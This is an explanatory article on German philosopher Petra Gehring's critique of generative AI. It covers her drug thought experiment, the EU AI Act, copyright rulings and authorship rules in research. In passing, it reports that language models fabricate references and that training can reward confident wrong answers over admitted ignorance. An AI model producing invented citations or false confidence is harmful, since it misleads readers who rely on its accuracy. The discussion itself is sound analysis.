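# Petra Gehring on Generative AI in Science and Scholarship

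## Who Petra Gehring is and where she has spoken about generative AI

Petra Gehring (born 1961) is a German philosopher who has been Professor of Theoretical Philosophy at the Technical University of Darmstadt since 2002. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, she became a critic of generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound from patterns learned in large collections of existing works. She argues that companies put it on the market without testing it first, and that its use puts authorship and readers' trust in texts at risk. She works within German research policy, where she directs a publicly supported centre for digital questions and has chaired a council that advises the federal and state governments.

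### Career and posts

According to TU Darmstadt, Gehring studied philosophy, political science and law at Gießen, Marburg and Bochum, and her research areas range from metaphysics and its critics to biotechnologies and digital infrastructures. *Petra Gehring*, a profile by her publisher Suhrkamp, adds the methods of the digital humanities, which use computers to study texts and other cultural works. She has experience with the machine processing of text. She was a principal investigator in a doctoral programme on knowledge discovery in scientific literature, and her current research includes the digital analysis of metaphors.

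One of her specialities is metaphorology, the study of how figures of speech steer thinking about a subject. In the title of her 2025 article, she asks whether generative AI is "a kind of force of nature" and puts the abbreviation for AI in quotation marks. She also studies applied ethics as a political field. Her 2024 book *Malleable Expertise* is a history of how bioethics established itself in Germany between science, politics and the public. Her work on bioethics may have influenced her decision to compare AI with a drug.

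It is only partly clear which posts Gehring holds in late 2026. She became scientific director of the Centre Responsible Digitality (ZEVEDI), in the state of Hesse, in April 2020, and ZEVEDI still named her in that post in May 2026, with the lawyers Florian Möslein and Michael Bäuerle as vice directors. It is less certain whether she still chairs the German Council for Scientific Information Infrastructures (RfII). The council confirmed her as chair on 25 March 2025 for one more year (RfII 2025). That term ended in spring 2026, and the council's third mandate ran "at first" only to the end of October 2026 (RfII 2022). In November 2025, TU Darmstadt listed her as a current member of the German Science Council's evaluation commission.

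### What the German science bodies do

ZEVEDI brings together researchers from Hessian universities to study the ethical and legal sides of digital change. It runs research projects, shares its results with society and business, and advises policymakers. According to ZEVEDI's *about us*, the centre has existed since November 2019, with support from the Hessian ministry for digital affairs. Maedche (2025) presents the centre in *Interview with Alexander Benlian on the "Center Responsible Digitality"*, part of a series on non-university digital institutes that also covers the Weizenbaum Institute and the bidt.

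The Joint Science Conference, in which the federal and state governments coordinate research policy, set up the RfII as a national council to advise them and the research organisations on data collections, libraries, computing services and other infrastructure that researchers need. Its 24 unpaid members serve in a personal capacity. They are people from infrastructure facilities, researchers who use those facilities, and people from public life and from federal and state science ministries. The council's entry in the parliamentary lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 924,405 euros in public funding for 2025, half from the federal government and half from the states. According to the entry, the RfII also comments on bills about digitalisation, data and AI wherever they affect science, and Bundestag committees invite its members to their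 sessions. In February 2026, for instance, it sent the research ministry its comments on a draft law about data for research.

The German Science Council (Wissenschaftsrat) advises the federal and state governments on a broader range of questions, including the structure and quality of universities and research institutes. Its Scientific Commission, chaired by the logistics scholar Julia Arlinghaus as of June 2026, consists largely of active researchers appointed by the Federal President. One is Wolfgang Lehner of Dresden, who chaired a focus group on AI in research that became an official working group of the Science Council in July 2025, according to TU Dresden's *Re-appointment of Wolfgang Lehner to the German Science and Humanities Council* (2026). Gehring sits on the evaluation commission, which examines research institutions. The two councils sometimes take up the same question. For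 example, both recommended making Germany's national research data infrastructure permanent, a recommendation that social science data experts welcomed in KonsortSWD's *RatSWD Statement on the Development of the NFDI* (2026).

The German Research Foundation (DFG) has a different kind of influence because it is Germany's main public funder of research. A university that wants its grants must adopt its rules of good research practice, which cover honesty, authorship, sources and documentation. The DFG also pays for libraries and information systems. According to the DFG's *Aus der Deutschen Forschungsgemeinschaft* (2026), its committee for that field discussed in February 2026 how to bring scattered digital collections together and make them work with one another. Gehring knows the foundation as a grant holder. She was speaker of two of its research training groups for doctoral researchers,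 "Technification and Society" until 2006 and "Topology of Technology" until 2015.

### Her statements, and whose views they are

Gehring has held so many posts that her name is associated with many texts she did not write alone, and readers can easily mistake a committee's opinion for hers. Texts and interviews in her own name give her view. Texts from a project she co-led give a view she shares with the other leaders. A council paper gives the council's view, even if she chaired the council when it came out.

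The RfII's position paper of 4 July 2025, covered in Netzwerk Universitätsmedizin's *RfII publishes position paper on the future of scientific information infrastructures* (2025), is therefore a statement by the whole council, including its ministry members. When Gehring tells the press what the council will put into its next paper, she speaks as its chair.

In 2023 ZEVEDI ran a nine-month project on the debate about AI text generators, and the resulting volume, *KI:Text*, contains a chapter by Gehring. Only the chapter counts as hers, because ZEVEDI's *Discourses of disruptive digital technologies using the example of AI text generators* lists Gerhard Schreiber, Lukas Ohly and Hermann-Josef Große Kracht as the project's leaders. She did co-lead a later project on authorship with the novelist and copyright campaigner Nina George. ZEVEDI's *Generative AI and creative authorship in knowledge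 work and literature* dates that project from October 2023 to March 2025. A press release on the science news service idw names the two as joint leaders, so its complaints about large technology companies are attributable to both of them.

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Gehring and four colleagues also published guidelines for university ethics committees that review AI research projects, and an English version followed in 2023, according to a publication list from TU Darmstadt (2025). TU Darmstadt, her university, has a guide for students and lecturers, *Handreichung zu generativer KI für Studierende und Lehrende*, with sections on the critical aspects of generative AI and on good research practice, but it is an institutional text and doesn't show what Gehring herself thinks.

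The podcast is where it is easiest to mistake other people's views for Gehring's. She has hosted *Digitalgespräch* with the physicist and philosopher Marlene Görger since May 2021, and ZEVEDI's *Podcast Digitalgespräch* lists 77 numbered episodes up to 31 March 2026. An expert explains a subject and the two hosts ask questions. In the episode behind ZEVEDI's *The Execution of the AI Act* (2025), for example, the law professor Domenik Wendt explains which parts of the European Union's AI law already apply, then discusses with the hosts whether the law can prevent harm. His answers are not necessarily Gehring's views, and a host's question is not a statement of belief, though the choice of guests gives some indication of what the hosts thought worth asking about. In one bonus episode, "Switching Sides" of 24 April 2024, Gehring and Görger were the guests.

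The table gives the main dated items since ChatGPT's release, with each one's standing under this rule.

| Date | Kind and venue | Subject | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Podcast, episode 36, with Chris Biemann (Universität Hamburg) | How computers handle language | The guest's |
| 29 January 2024 | Chapter in the volume *KI:Text* | Law and policy for generative AI, with a thought experiment about a drug | Gehring's |
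| 28 May 2024 | Podcast, episode 52, with Nina George | Copyright and the value of human authorship | The guest's |
| 3 September 2024 | Podcast, episode 55, with Ramin Yahyapour (Universität Göttingen) | Universities and the large IT companies | The guest's |
| 10–11 December 2024 | Public symposium in Darmstadt, organised with Nina George | Generative AI and authorship in scholarship and literature | Shared |
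| 17 December 2024 | Podcast, bonus episode, with Paul Nemitz (European Commission) | Who holds power in the age of AI | The guest's |
| 2025, issue 3 | Article in the journal *Weiterbildung*, pp. 26–28 | Sequel to the 2024 chapter | Gehring's |
| 18 November 2025 | Podcast, episode 72, with Domenik Wendt | How the EU's AI law takes effect | The guest's |
| 31 March 2026 | Podcast, episode 77, with Kai Welp (GEMA, a music rights society) | GEMA's disputes with OpenAI and the music generator Suno | The guest's |

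The public radio station Deutschlandfunk and the book trade magazine *Börsenblatt* also covered the symposium. Any quotations from Gehring in their reports are second-hand and were selected by the journalists.

Gehring has published little on generative AI under her own name for someone so visible in the debate, mainly one chapter and a three-page sequel. The podcast better shows how the subject widened. In May 2023, episode 36 (by ZEVEDI's numbering) was still about how a computer can deal with language at all. A year later, the guests were discussing copyright and universities' dependence on suppliers.

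### How a language model produces text

The question of May 2023 has a fairly short answer. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, the kind of generative AI that developers train to continue text one fragment at a time. A fragment (engineers say "token") may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model takes all the fragments so far and computes, for every fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program then draws one fragment by lot, with likelier fragments favoured, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps:

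$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the fragment at position $i$, and the bar means "given everything before it".

The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the model training data, which is text often copied from the internet. At each position, they compare the model's probabilities with the fragment that actually follows and calculate a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right fragment. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the penalty. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a program that can continue almost any passage in a suitable style. In a later stage, developers turn the program into a chatbot by rewarding answers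 that human raters or other programs prefer.

The basic penalty measures agreement with what people have written, not truth. For well-known facts the two mostly coincide. The training data give the year of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* so often that nearly all the probability falls on 1781. But if the data mention the year of an obscure dissertation only once or never, the probability spreads over many plausible years. If ten years share it equally, the program prints a wrong one nine times out of ten, in a sentence as grammatical as the one about Kant. Scholarly references are especially prone to error because they consist of several such details. If author, title, journal, year and page numbers are each right nine times in ten, independently of one another, all five are right only about 59 per cent of the time.

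A language model can write fluently and still get facts wrong because every sentence in its training data helps it with grammar and tone, while a particular date may depend on one sentence or on none. Its prose therefore stays fluent even when it lacks the information, whereas a poorly prepared student's prose would often falter. Later training can make this worse, because a rater who cannot check a date may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance.

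German universities now teach how language models work along with the rules for using them. Universität Bielefeld's *Didaktische Handreichung zur Nutzung generativer KI in Studium und Lehre* (2025) covers language models before academic integrity and data protection. People disagree about what generative AI means for research. In *ChatGPT als doppelte Herausforderung für die Wissenschaft*, Albrecht wrote from the standpoint of technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely effects on society to inform political decisions. He noted that many people saw text generators as a threat to scientists' integrity and skills, but he also saw a huge potential to improve research, in the arts and qualitative social sciences as well as in quantitative fields.

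Generative AI products have changed considerably since Gehring began writing about them. ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out. By late 2026 the leading systems search, run programs and work through long intermediate steps before they answer, which removes many of the early errors. Searching helps because the software adds the pages it finds to the text the model continues. The model can still summarise a real page wrongly, in prose as fluent as that of an accurate summary.

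## The drug thought experiment and the case for testing AI products before release

Gehring made her case for testing in a short chapter published in January 2024 (pp. 355–360). Its title, "Rechtspolitische Bemessung möglicher gesellschaftlicher Gefahren digitaler Technologien?", is a question about whether law and policy can gauge the dangers that digital technologies may pose to society. The chapter consists of two thought experiments and a discussion described in the subtitle as a consideration. It closes the part on law and regulation in *KI:Text* (Schreiber and Ohly 2024), after chapters on ethics and on ChatGPT in legal scholarship. According to ZEVEDI, the project behind the volume held its conference on 25 and 26 August 2023, so Gehring was writing about ChatGPT when it had been public for roughly a year.

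### A powder that makes people eloquent

In the first thought experiment (pp. 355–356), a subsidiary of a US-Indian pharmaceutical group called Open Imagination launches a synthetic drug. The subsidiary used to be a state-funded non-profit research institution. The drug is a free, pleasant-tasting white powder in small sachets. People who take it feel good and become eloquent for several hours. They speak and write quickly and with nuance, even in several languages, but they lose the ability when the drug wears off and have learnt nothing. The powder seems to have no physical side effects, though the state has yet to test for them. Reinmann (2024), an education researcher at the University of Hamburg, quotes the passage in full in an essay on thought experiments about AI.

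The powder does impair the mind. Users hallucinate important content and talk nonsense without noticing. Their error rate is about 20 per cent, and the errors are hard to predict. Nobody can take responsibility for what they say in this state, and their words are usable only after laborious checks. The company delivers the powder all over the world without warning the authorities. Sachets arrive unrequested in letterboxes, machines at bus stops and in supermarket car parks dispense packs of ten, and schools and universities receive whole containers. Young people sip the powder like sherbet and laugh at the nonsense they talk.

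In Gehring's scenario, the volume of communication, much of it meaningless, changes work and public life. People grow suspicious, and somebody has to label and check every text, unless people put up with the rubbish, which also happens. Some say these are only words. Others warn that a society which starts to despise its own communication will need authoritarian means to keep order. But nobody can keep people off the drug, because they enjoy the chatter and their own creativity. They would rather listen to experts who call for more tolerance of errors. The education system announces that it will teach error-free writing in a sober state only to the highly gifted, and for a fee. Political parties promise to secure the supply. Soon hardly anyone is sober, and people no longer know who someone is speaking as, or whether that person means it.

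Most of this resembles ChatGPT closely enough that readers in 2024 needed no key. The fit is uneven, though.

| In the story | Counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A former state-funded non-profit launches the drug | OpenAI, founded as a non-profit in 2015, launches ChatGPT | Close, but private donors funded OpenAI |
| Free sachets arrive unrequested | Free use of ChatGPT after signing up | Loose in 2022, closer since companies built AI into office software and search engines |
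| Eloquence in several languages while the drug lasts | Fluent text in many languages while the program is in use | Close |
| Users learn nothing | Users can hand in good texts without learning to write them | Depends on how they use it |
| 20 per cent errors that users do not notice | False statements in fluent prose | Right in kind, dated as a rate |
| State tests still to come | No legal duty to test ChatGPT before its release | Close |
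| Containers for schools and universities | Students took up ChatGPT by themselves, and institutions bought access later | Order reversed |
| Labels and checks for every text | Labelling rules for some AI text | Partly real |
| Lessons in sober writing for a gifted few, for a fee | None so far | A warning about the future |

The biggest difference between the powder and ChatGPT is that the powder acts on the speakers themselves, who cannot notice their errors while it lasts. A scholar who uses ChatGPT still has intact judgement, and can read the draft, look up the references and delete what is wrong before anyone else sees it. Users are therefore much easier to hold responsible than Gehring's story suggests. The problem remains, though, because a user who knows little about the subject will miss many of the same errors, and checking a text can take longer than producing it.

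### From the story to a demand

Gehring herself calls the scenario "unrealistic", as Reinmann reports. No state would allow it, because medicines can endanger health and public safety and therefore have to pass strict state tests. A reader who finds the launch of the powder absurd then has to explain why the launch of ChatGPT was acceptable. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

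1. The state tests medicines before sale because they can harm people and public safety.
2. Generative AI can also harm people and society.
3. Generative AI is a product that companies make and decide to release. It is no force of nature.
4. So the state should test generative AI before companies release it.

The conclusion also needs the premise that products with comparable dangers deserve comparable treatment. The law does not treat every risky product like a medicine. Makers of most toys and many machines check their own goods and declare that they meet EU standards. Nobody in Germany tests a newspaper before it appears, because the constitution forbids censorship. A text generator resembles a medicine, a machine and a printing press in some ways. A state office that judged what text such a program may produce would soon face questions of free expression. Gehring's argument is stronger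 for testing what the product does to its users than for testing the opinions in its output.

The third premise is well supported. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an earlier language model, for about nine months because it feared misuse. In spring 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended the service there for about four weeks, until it had made changes. So companies can wait, and states can intervene. However, the Italian order came months after the release and concerned personal data, not the quality of texts. Later intervention is also useless against models that a company has published for download, because users keep their copies and the files can't be recalled as the sachets could. This is a good reason to test before release.

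Gehring gave this premise more weight in 2025. According to Reinmann, the 2024 chapter already opposed the belief that generative AI is an unavoidable natural event. Gehring titled the sequel "Generative 'KI': eine Art Naturgewalt?" ("Generative 'AI': A Kind of Force of Nature?"), and in the subtitle she described the two thought experiments as "weitergedreht" (given another turn). The sequel appeared in *Weiterbildung*, a journal on continuing education, so she was now addressing people who teach adults as well as those who think about law.

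The second premise needs the most support and gets the least from the story. Gehring decided that the powder causes errors, distrust and dependence, so the story cannot be evidence that ChatGPT does. She also gave the powder few benefits beyond pleasure and a temporary, unreliable eloquence. Regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its harms, and they approve some very harmful cancer drugs on that basis. If Albrecht is right about what text generators could do for research, a fair test could end in approval, and every month of testing would delay those benefits.

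### Reinmann's reading

Reinmann co-wrote a chapter on university teaching for the same volume, so she isn't a complete outsider. In her essay, she asks what thought experiments can do for research on AI in higher education, with Gehring's as her main example. She takes four functions from the literature: a thought experiment can illustrate a moral claim, give reasons for or against it, test it by working through its consequences, or prompt new ideas.

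According to Reinmann, Gehring mainly wants to illustrate the thesis that politicians are evading their responsibility over the use of ChatGPT. Reinmann thinks the story also gives reasons to reject the belief in an unavoidable natural event and to examine new digital products before companies offer them worldwide. She adds that readers could use the story to ask how to avoid its ending, or which kind of education with AI they would want at all, though Gehring does not suggest this use.

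Gehring is right, in a limited sense, that the story gives reasons. As she says herself, the outcome of an illustrative thought experiment is settled from the start. The drug story can still expose an inconsistency, since people who would never accept such a launch from a pharmaceutical company accepted it from a software company. That inconsistency needs explaining, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the software is.

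Reinmann sees diffused responsibility as the central risk in the story. When masses of people use AI, errors often go undetected and hardly anyone feels responsible for them. She also finds a loss of control, both by individuals over themselves and by society as a whole. She considers the early scenes and the disputes over checks easy to recognise today, for example in school and university exams. She sees no parallel yet to the authoritarian measures and the fee-paying lessons, and reads them as an invitation to think the present course through to its end.

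She then sketches what other thought experiments could add. More analogies of Gehring's kind could examine single risks, such as the loss of skills. Others could look for hidden mechanisms, such as how AI creates distrust between students and teachers. For these, she suggests reversing a familiar situation by imagining that people had to carry out the machine's processes from the inside. The philosopher John Searle did this with his Chinese room, in which a person follows rules for handling Chinese characters without understanding them. For conflicts between values, she proposes three versions of one scenario: every student gets an artificial study companion, robots fill the teaching rooms, or students can have chips implanted as a learning aid. Finally, an odd invention might lead to new ways of dealing with AI, as Robert Nozick's imaginary machine for producing any experience one likes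 did for thinking about happiness. She admits that she lacks the imagination to come up with such an invention herself.

Running several versions is the most useful of these ideas because it can improve Gehring's story. The powder is intoxicating, free, everywhere and unreliable, so a reader who recoils from it cannot tell which feature is to blame. If the error rate were 2 per cent, or zero, people would still learn nothing and would not know who they were speaking as. If the launch still seems wrong in that case, accuracy is not the main issue, and better models will not resolve it.

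### What a trial would measure

Drug trials work because researchers can decide in advance which outcomes to count. In Germany, the company Grünenthal sold the sedative thalidomide from 1957 to 1961, and the drug caused severe malformations in thousands of children. Doctors could see the harm and trace it to the drug. Germany did not require companies to prove the safety and efficacy of a new medicine before sale until the Medicines Act of 1976.

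Some harms in Gehring's story can be counted just as well. Researchers could ask one group to answer questions with a chatbot and another without it, then compare the errors. With one answer per person and the usual statistical standards, about 200 people in each group would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 20 per cent from one of 10 per cent. The researchers could also plant false statements in the chatbot's output and record how many users notice them. A writing test some months later, without the chatbot, would show whether the users had learnt anything. These tests were all feasible before November 2022 and would have covered the powder's effects on the person who takes it.

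A chatbot's effects on people who don't use it are harder to measure. If readers gradually stop trusting texts, the damage reaches these people too, and a comparison of individual users will miss it. Similarly, a trial of an antibiotic shows whether it cures the patient, but not the resistance that builds up across a population over years. To study trust, researchers would have to release a chatbot in some towns or universities but not in others, and wait. By late 2026, it would be very hard to find a comparison group that AI text has not reached. This is a reason to have tested early, but because any loss of trust would be gradual, no trial of reasonable length would have settled the question Gehring cares about most.

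AI products differ from medicines in two other ways that would make them hard to test. A pill keeps the same composition for decades, while developers replace their models within months, so by the end of a long trial, often nobody would still be using the product tested. Regulators also approve a medicine for particular illnesses, whereas people use the same chatbot to draft love letters and summarise clinical studies. An error rate that is acceptable for love letters may be far too high for clinical summaries.

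### The 20 per cent figure in 2026

Gehring's figure of 20 per cent is hypothetical, and she does not say whether it refers to sentences, facts or whole answers. It was a fair guess for some scholarly tasks at the time. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and checked the references. They found that 55 per cent of the references from GPT-3.5 were fabricated, compared with 18 per cent of those from the newer GPT-4.

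The best models of late 2026 do much better on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best got 2 to 4 per cent wrong on a single try, a tenth to a fifth of Gehring's figure. But when the researchers counted a question as solved only if a model got it right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, the average error rate rose to 14 per cent, not far from Gehring's figure.

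Neither result measures how often models err in everyday use. The researchers based the questions on ones that some model had already got wrong, which makes the test harder than ordinary work. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and it has little to do with a drug for speaking and writing. On the other hand, easy questions barely test language models on obscure references, where they are weakest. The consistency result matters most for Gehring's argument, because she calls the powder's errors hard to predict. If a slight rewording can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a user who checks one answer learns little about the next.

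A lower error rate changes how much checking a text needs. If a text makes ten factual statements, each independently wrong with a probability of 20 per cent, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent, so a careful reader knows that something is probably wrong. At 3 per cent, the chance is about 74 per cent. Most such texts then contain no errors, and readers may stop looking for the errors in the rest.

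In *Generative KI für TA*, the technology assessors Eppler and Heil (2025) argue that the risks of generative AI have structural causes and persist even though developers constantly improve it. The gap between single tries and consistent answers fits their view. But the fall in the error rate counts against treating the risks as fixed in size, and a testing office would have to repeat its measurements with every generation of models.

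### What EU law requires before and after release

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, half a year after Gehring's chapter appeared. Since 2 August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, to document how they built and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before that date.

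Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if the training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to provoke unwanted behaviour, and reduce the risks it finds. After release it must report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, examine a model directly, order its withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

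This meets part of Gehring's demand, since the law now requires testing of the most powerful models. But the company does the testing itself and needs no approval from an authority before it releases the model. This is closer to the rules for machines than to those for medicines. The tests also cover different risks from those she had in mind. The legal definition of systemic risk does include harm to "society as a whole", which could cover a breakdown of trust in texts. But the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 does not include large quantities of everyday nonsense among the four risks that signatories must always examine, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

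The law is stricter about AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to decide on university admission, grade students or watch for cheating in exams. Providers must show before sale that these systems meet set requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy, and must monitor them afterwards. Providers of education systems may generally do this assessment themselves. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for such uses until December 2027 at the latest.

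Liability law supports Gehring's third premise more directly. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer for physical harm, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or destroyed data, but a false statement in a scholarly article doesn't fall into any of these categories. The AI Act also sets no maximum error rate for general-purpose chatbots, so a company that had met its duties on documentation, copyright and risk could lawfully offer one in the EU that was as unreliable as Gehring's powder.

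## Authorship, training data and trust in scholarly texts

Even if a chatbot met every legal requirement and made few errors, its readers might not know whose claims they were trusting. Gehring approached this problem through authorship in a project with the novelist Nina George from 2023 to 2025. George, honorary president of the European Writers' Council, came to TU Darmstadt's Institute of Philosophy as a fellow.

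### The project with Nina George

The two organised four colloquiums and the Darmstadt symposium "Content? Context!" of December 2024, which about 120 people attended. The symposium ended with ten recommendations, which were to form the basis of a "Darmstadt Declaration" in 2025. ZEVEDI's account of the project does not include their wording. In April 2026, it still listed the declaration as planned for 2025 and a book as in preparation.

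According to TU Darmstadt's press release *Generative KI und kreative Autorschaft in Wissensarbeit und Literatur* (2024), guests and audience were to work out recommendations for political decision-makers, the culture and media industries, and civil society. The list omits universities and research funders, which is odd for a project with "knowledge work" in its title. George also hoped for a standing committee, a "Wissensrat" (knowledge council), that would assess risks and carry political weight. Gehring is quoted in the release praising the project for bringing together linguistics, computer science, law and ethics. TU Darmstadt's *FiF Forum 2024* (2024) lists her as a speaker on AI and copyright the day after the symposium.

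### One argument, three claims

The project argues that AI companies disregard authors' rights by downloading their works in bulk to train models, without asking or paying, and then sell products that compete with the same authors. In ZEVEDI's summary, authors' work and rights are "first negated" and "then replaced".

This combines three claims that need separate evidence, because each could be true without the others. The legal claim is that the copying is unlawful. The economic claim is that the products take work and income from authors. The third claim is about what a text is: machine prose devalues human writing, because readers can no longer take a text as something a person meant. Translators could lose commissions even if companies licensed every book they used, and readers could be unsure who was responsible for a text without any translator losing work.

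For scholars, the economic claim is the weakest. The press release gives no figures for its claim that commissions for translators, graphic designers and authors are falling significantly, and few scholars live on commissions. In *Im Schatten der Kunst*, an essay on ZEVEDI's blog, Wallenfels (2026) notes that hardly anyone writes scholarly texts to make a lot of money, and that the public pays for much of the research anyway. In her view, the stakes are attribution, recognition and responsibility. Being named on publications helps scholars get jobs and grants, so a young researcher loses out when her findings circulate without her name, while a famous professor is hardly affected. Wallenfels wants authorship to be a practice of giving credit and taking responsibility, and doesn't want to rescue the idea of the author as a lone genius.

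ZEVEDI's statement that companies make no payment was too broad even when the project was running, though the complaint about missing consent has held up better. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal that gave Microsoft access to its content for an initial fee of about $10 million. Academic authors complained that nobody had asked them. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 per book, to settle a US lawsuit over pirated copies.

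### What copyright law allows

The main obstacle to the legal claim is the text and data mining exception, which Germany adopted in 2021 to implement an EU directive. It lets anyone, including a company, copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically for patterns, trends and correlations. They must delete the copies once they no longer need them. Rights holders can opt out, but for online works the opt-out must be machine-readable. A separate provision for non-commercial research has no opt-out.

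AI companies argue that the exception covers training because training is pattern analysis. The project's press release calls such readings of European law daring and says that the companies used protected works in a legal grey zone. German courts have since decided two cases that somewhat reduce the legal uncertainty.

In Hamburg, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had copied one of his pictures while building a dataset to train image generators. He lost in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025, because the judges found that the exceptions for text and data mining covered the copying. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over lyrics by German songwriters, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. GEMA largely won in November 2025. The court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, and that the text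 and data mining exception did not cover them because storing a work is different from analysing it.

The two decisions are compatible. A company may copy a work to analyse it, but it needs permission if the model ends up holding the work in retrievable form. ZEVEDI's *AI and the Value of Human Authorship* (2024), the description of Gehring and Görger's podcast with George, asks what rights authors can still claim once their works are in the training data, and the decisions give a partial answer. In April 2025 a Hungarian court referred related questions about Google's chatbot to the Court of Justice of the EU, whose answers bind national courts.

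The Munich ruling helps scholars less than songwriters. Models memorise texts mainly when they appear many times in the training data, and the internet contains far more copies of a hit song than of a journal article. Many scholars have also signed their rights over to publishers, so they can't decide whether to opt out. Others publish under open licences that allow commercial reuse as long as the user names the author. Scholars have a stronger case over pirated books, since the exception requires lawful access. Wallenfels mentions reports that Meta trained its models on pirated scholarly texts although employees apparently knew that the company needed a licence.

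De la Durantaye's statement to the Bundestag's culture committee, *Stellungnahme für das öffentliche Fachgespräch des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien* (2026), reported rights holders' fear that companies will use their works to build applications that replace them. The think tank iRights.Lab, in *Der GenKI-IR-Report* (2026), considers the economic harm real but rejects copyright as the remedy. Nobody can reliably measure what one work contributed to a company's revenue, or what its author lost. Payments based on copyright would also not reach open repositories, library collections and Wikipedia, even though they bear the cost of the companies' automated downloads. iRights.Lab instead proposes an earmarked EU-wide levy, and warns that closing off research and journalism would produce worse and more biased models.

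The levy is the better idea for scholarship, because the institutions that bear the costs often hold no copyright in what they provide. Digital humanities researchers, including Gehring, have to copy texts to analyse them, so a general attack on text and data mining could also harm them. But legislators could tighten the rule for companies without changing the research provision.

### What readers may assume about a text

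Even with a levy or a licence, readers would not know who is speaking to them. The drug story ends with this question, and Reinmann reads it as being about the erosion of trust and identity. Gehring's 2024 chapter also contains the word "Sinnsimulatoren" (simulators of meaning), which fits the idea that a text can appear intentional even if nobody meant it.

Feldhoff (2026) writes in *Anschluss gesucht*, a post on the German Sociological Association's blog, that such a simulation would disturb how people read texts. They read a text as a message that a person, an institution or a procedure stands behind, which is why a law affects them differently from a private note. In science, names and citations record who is responsible for a finding, and researchers build their reputations on that record.

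His list complicates Gehring's position. If an institution can stand behind a law that no single person wrote, then someone can stand behind a text without having composed it. Ministers give speeches written by their staff, and voters rightly hold them to what they say. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires labels on AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. However, readers expect more of a scholar than of a minister. They assume that she knows the material, and a promise to take the blame for errors can't replace that knowledge.

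Generative AI also makes sources hard to trace. In an earlier description of the project, ZEVEDI objected that generative AI paraphrases existing works without clearly disclosing its data, and that companies keep those sources in a "black box". A scholarly reference lets readers check a claim and credits whoever made it first. A chatbot that searches the web can help with the checking by linking to the pages it found, but it cannot do the same for the works it was trained on. Training spreads the influence of each text over billions of numbers, and usually not even the developer can tell which works contributed to a given sentence. Companies could publish complete lists of their training data, and should be more open about it, but even a complete list would not show which works to cite for that sentence.

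### The rules on authorship and disclosure

German research organisations decided early on that a language model cannot be an author. Frisch, Hagenström and Reeg (2023), in *Textgenerierende KI und gute wissenschaftliche Praxis*, derived this from the DFG's code of conduct after a June 2023 workshop held by the German Research Ombudsman, a national contact point for research integrity. A model cannot agree to the final version of a text or share responsibility for it, and Guideline 14 of the code requires an author to do both, as well as to make a genuine, traceable contribution to the content.

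Researchers were less certain of the answer than the ombudsman's office was. Frisch and colleagues cite a survey of scholars in science and technology studies in which 25 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that authors should be able to list language models as co-authors. In 2019, Springer had already published a summary of research on lithium-ion batteries under the name of a program, Beta Writer.

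In 2023 Katharina Beier, whom Frisch and colleagues cite, stressed that a model could not choose a focus or select and weigh material, and that this was the researchers' job. By late 2026, models do all of this on request, with varying success. The case against listing them as authors therefore rests on consent and responsibility rather than on the third criterion, contribution. The harder question is what the human has contributed. Around the time of Beier's comments, Doris Weßels suggested that students declare they had used AI tools in a "steering" role. George would probably find that too little. In a conversation with Hannes Bajohr and Paterno, published as *Killt ChatGPT den Deutschaufsatz?* (2025), she said that people who write a book constantly reflect on what they have written and reach new insights as they write. She was speaking of literature, but many historians and philosophers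 would say the same of their own work.

In September 2023, the DFG's executive committee said that it did not want to exclude generative models from research. It asked authors to state which models they had used, for what purpose and to what extent, and made them responsible for any resulting plagiarism. Publishers have similar rules. PH Weingarten, a university of education, compared the policies of the large publishers as of November 2024 and found that they all required authors to declare their use of AI, but gave different instructions, or none, on how to do so. Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Leibniz Empfehlung zur KI* adds that researchers should first consider whether using AI makes sense for their method and subject.

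### A literature review drafted by a model

Suppose an education researcher is writing an article about homework and asks a model with web search to review the literature. The model returns four pages that cite 40 studies and divide the field into three schools of thought. She improves the wording, adds a note that a language model helped draft the section, and submits the article.

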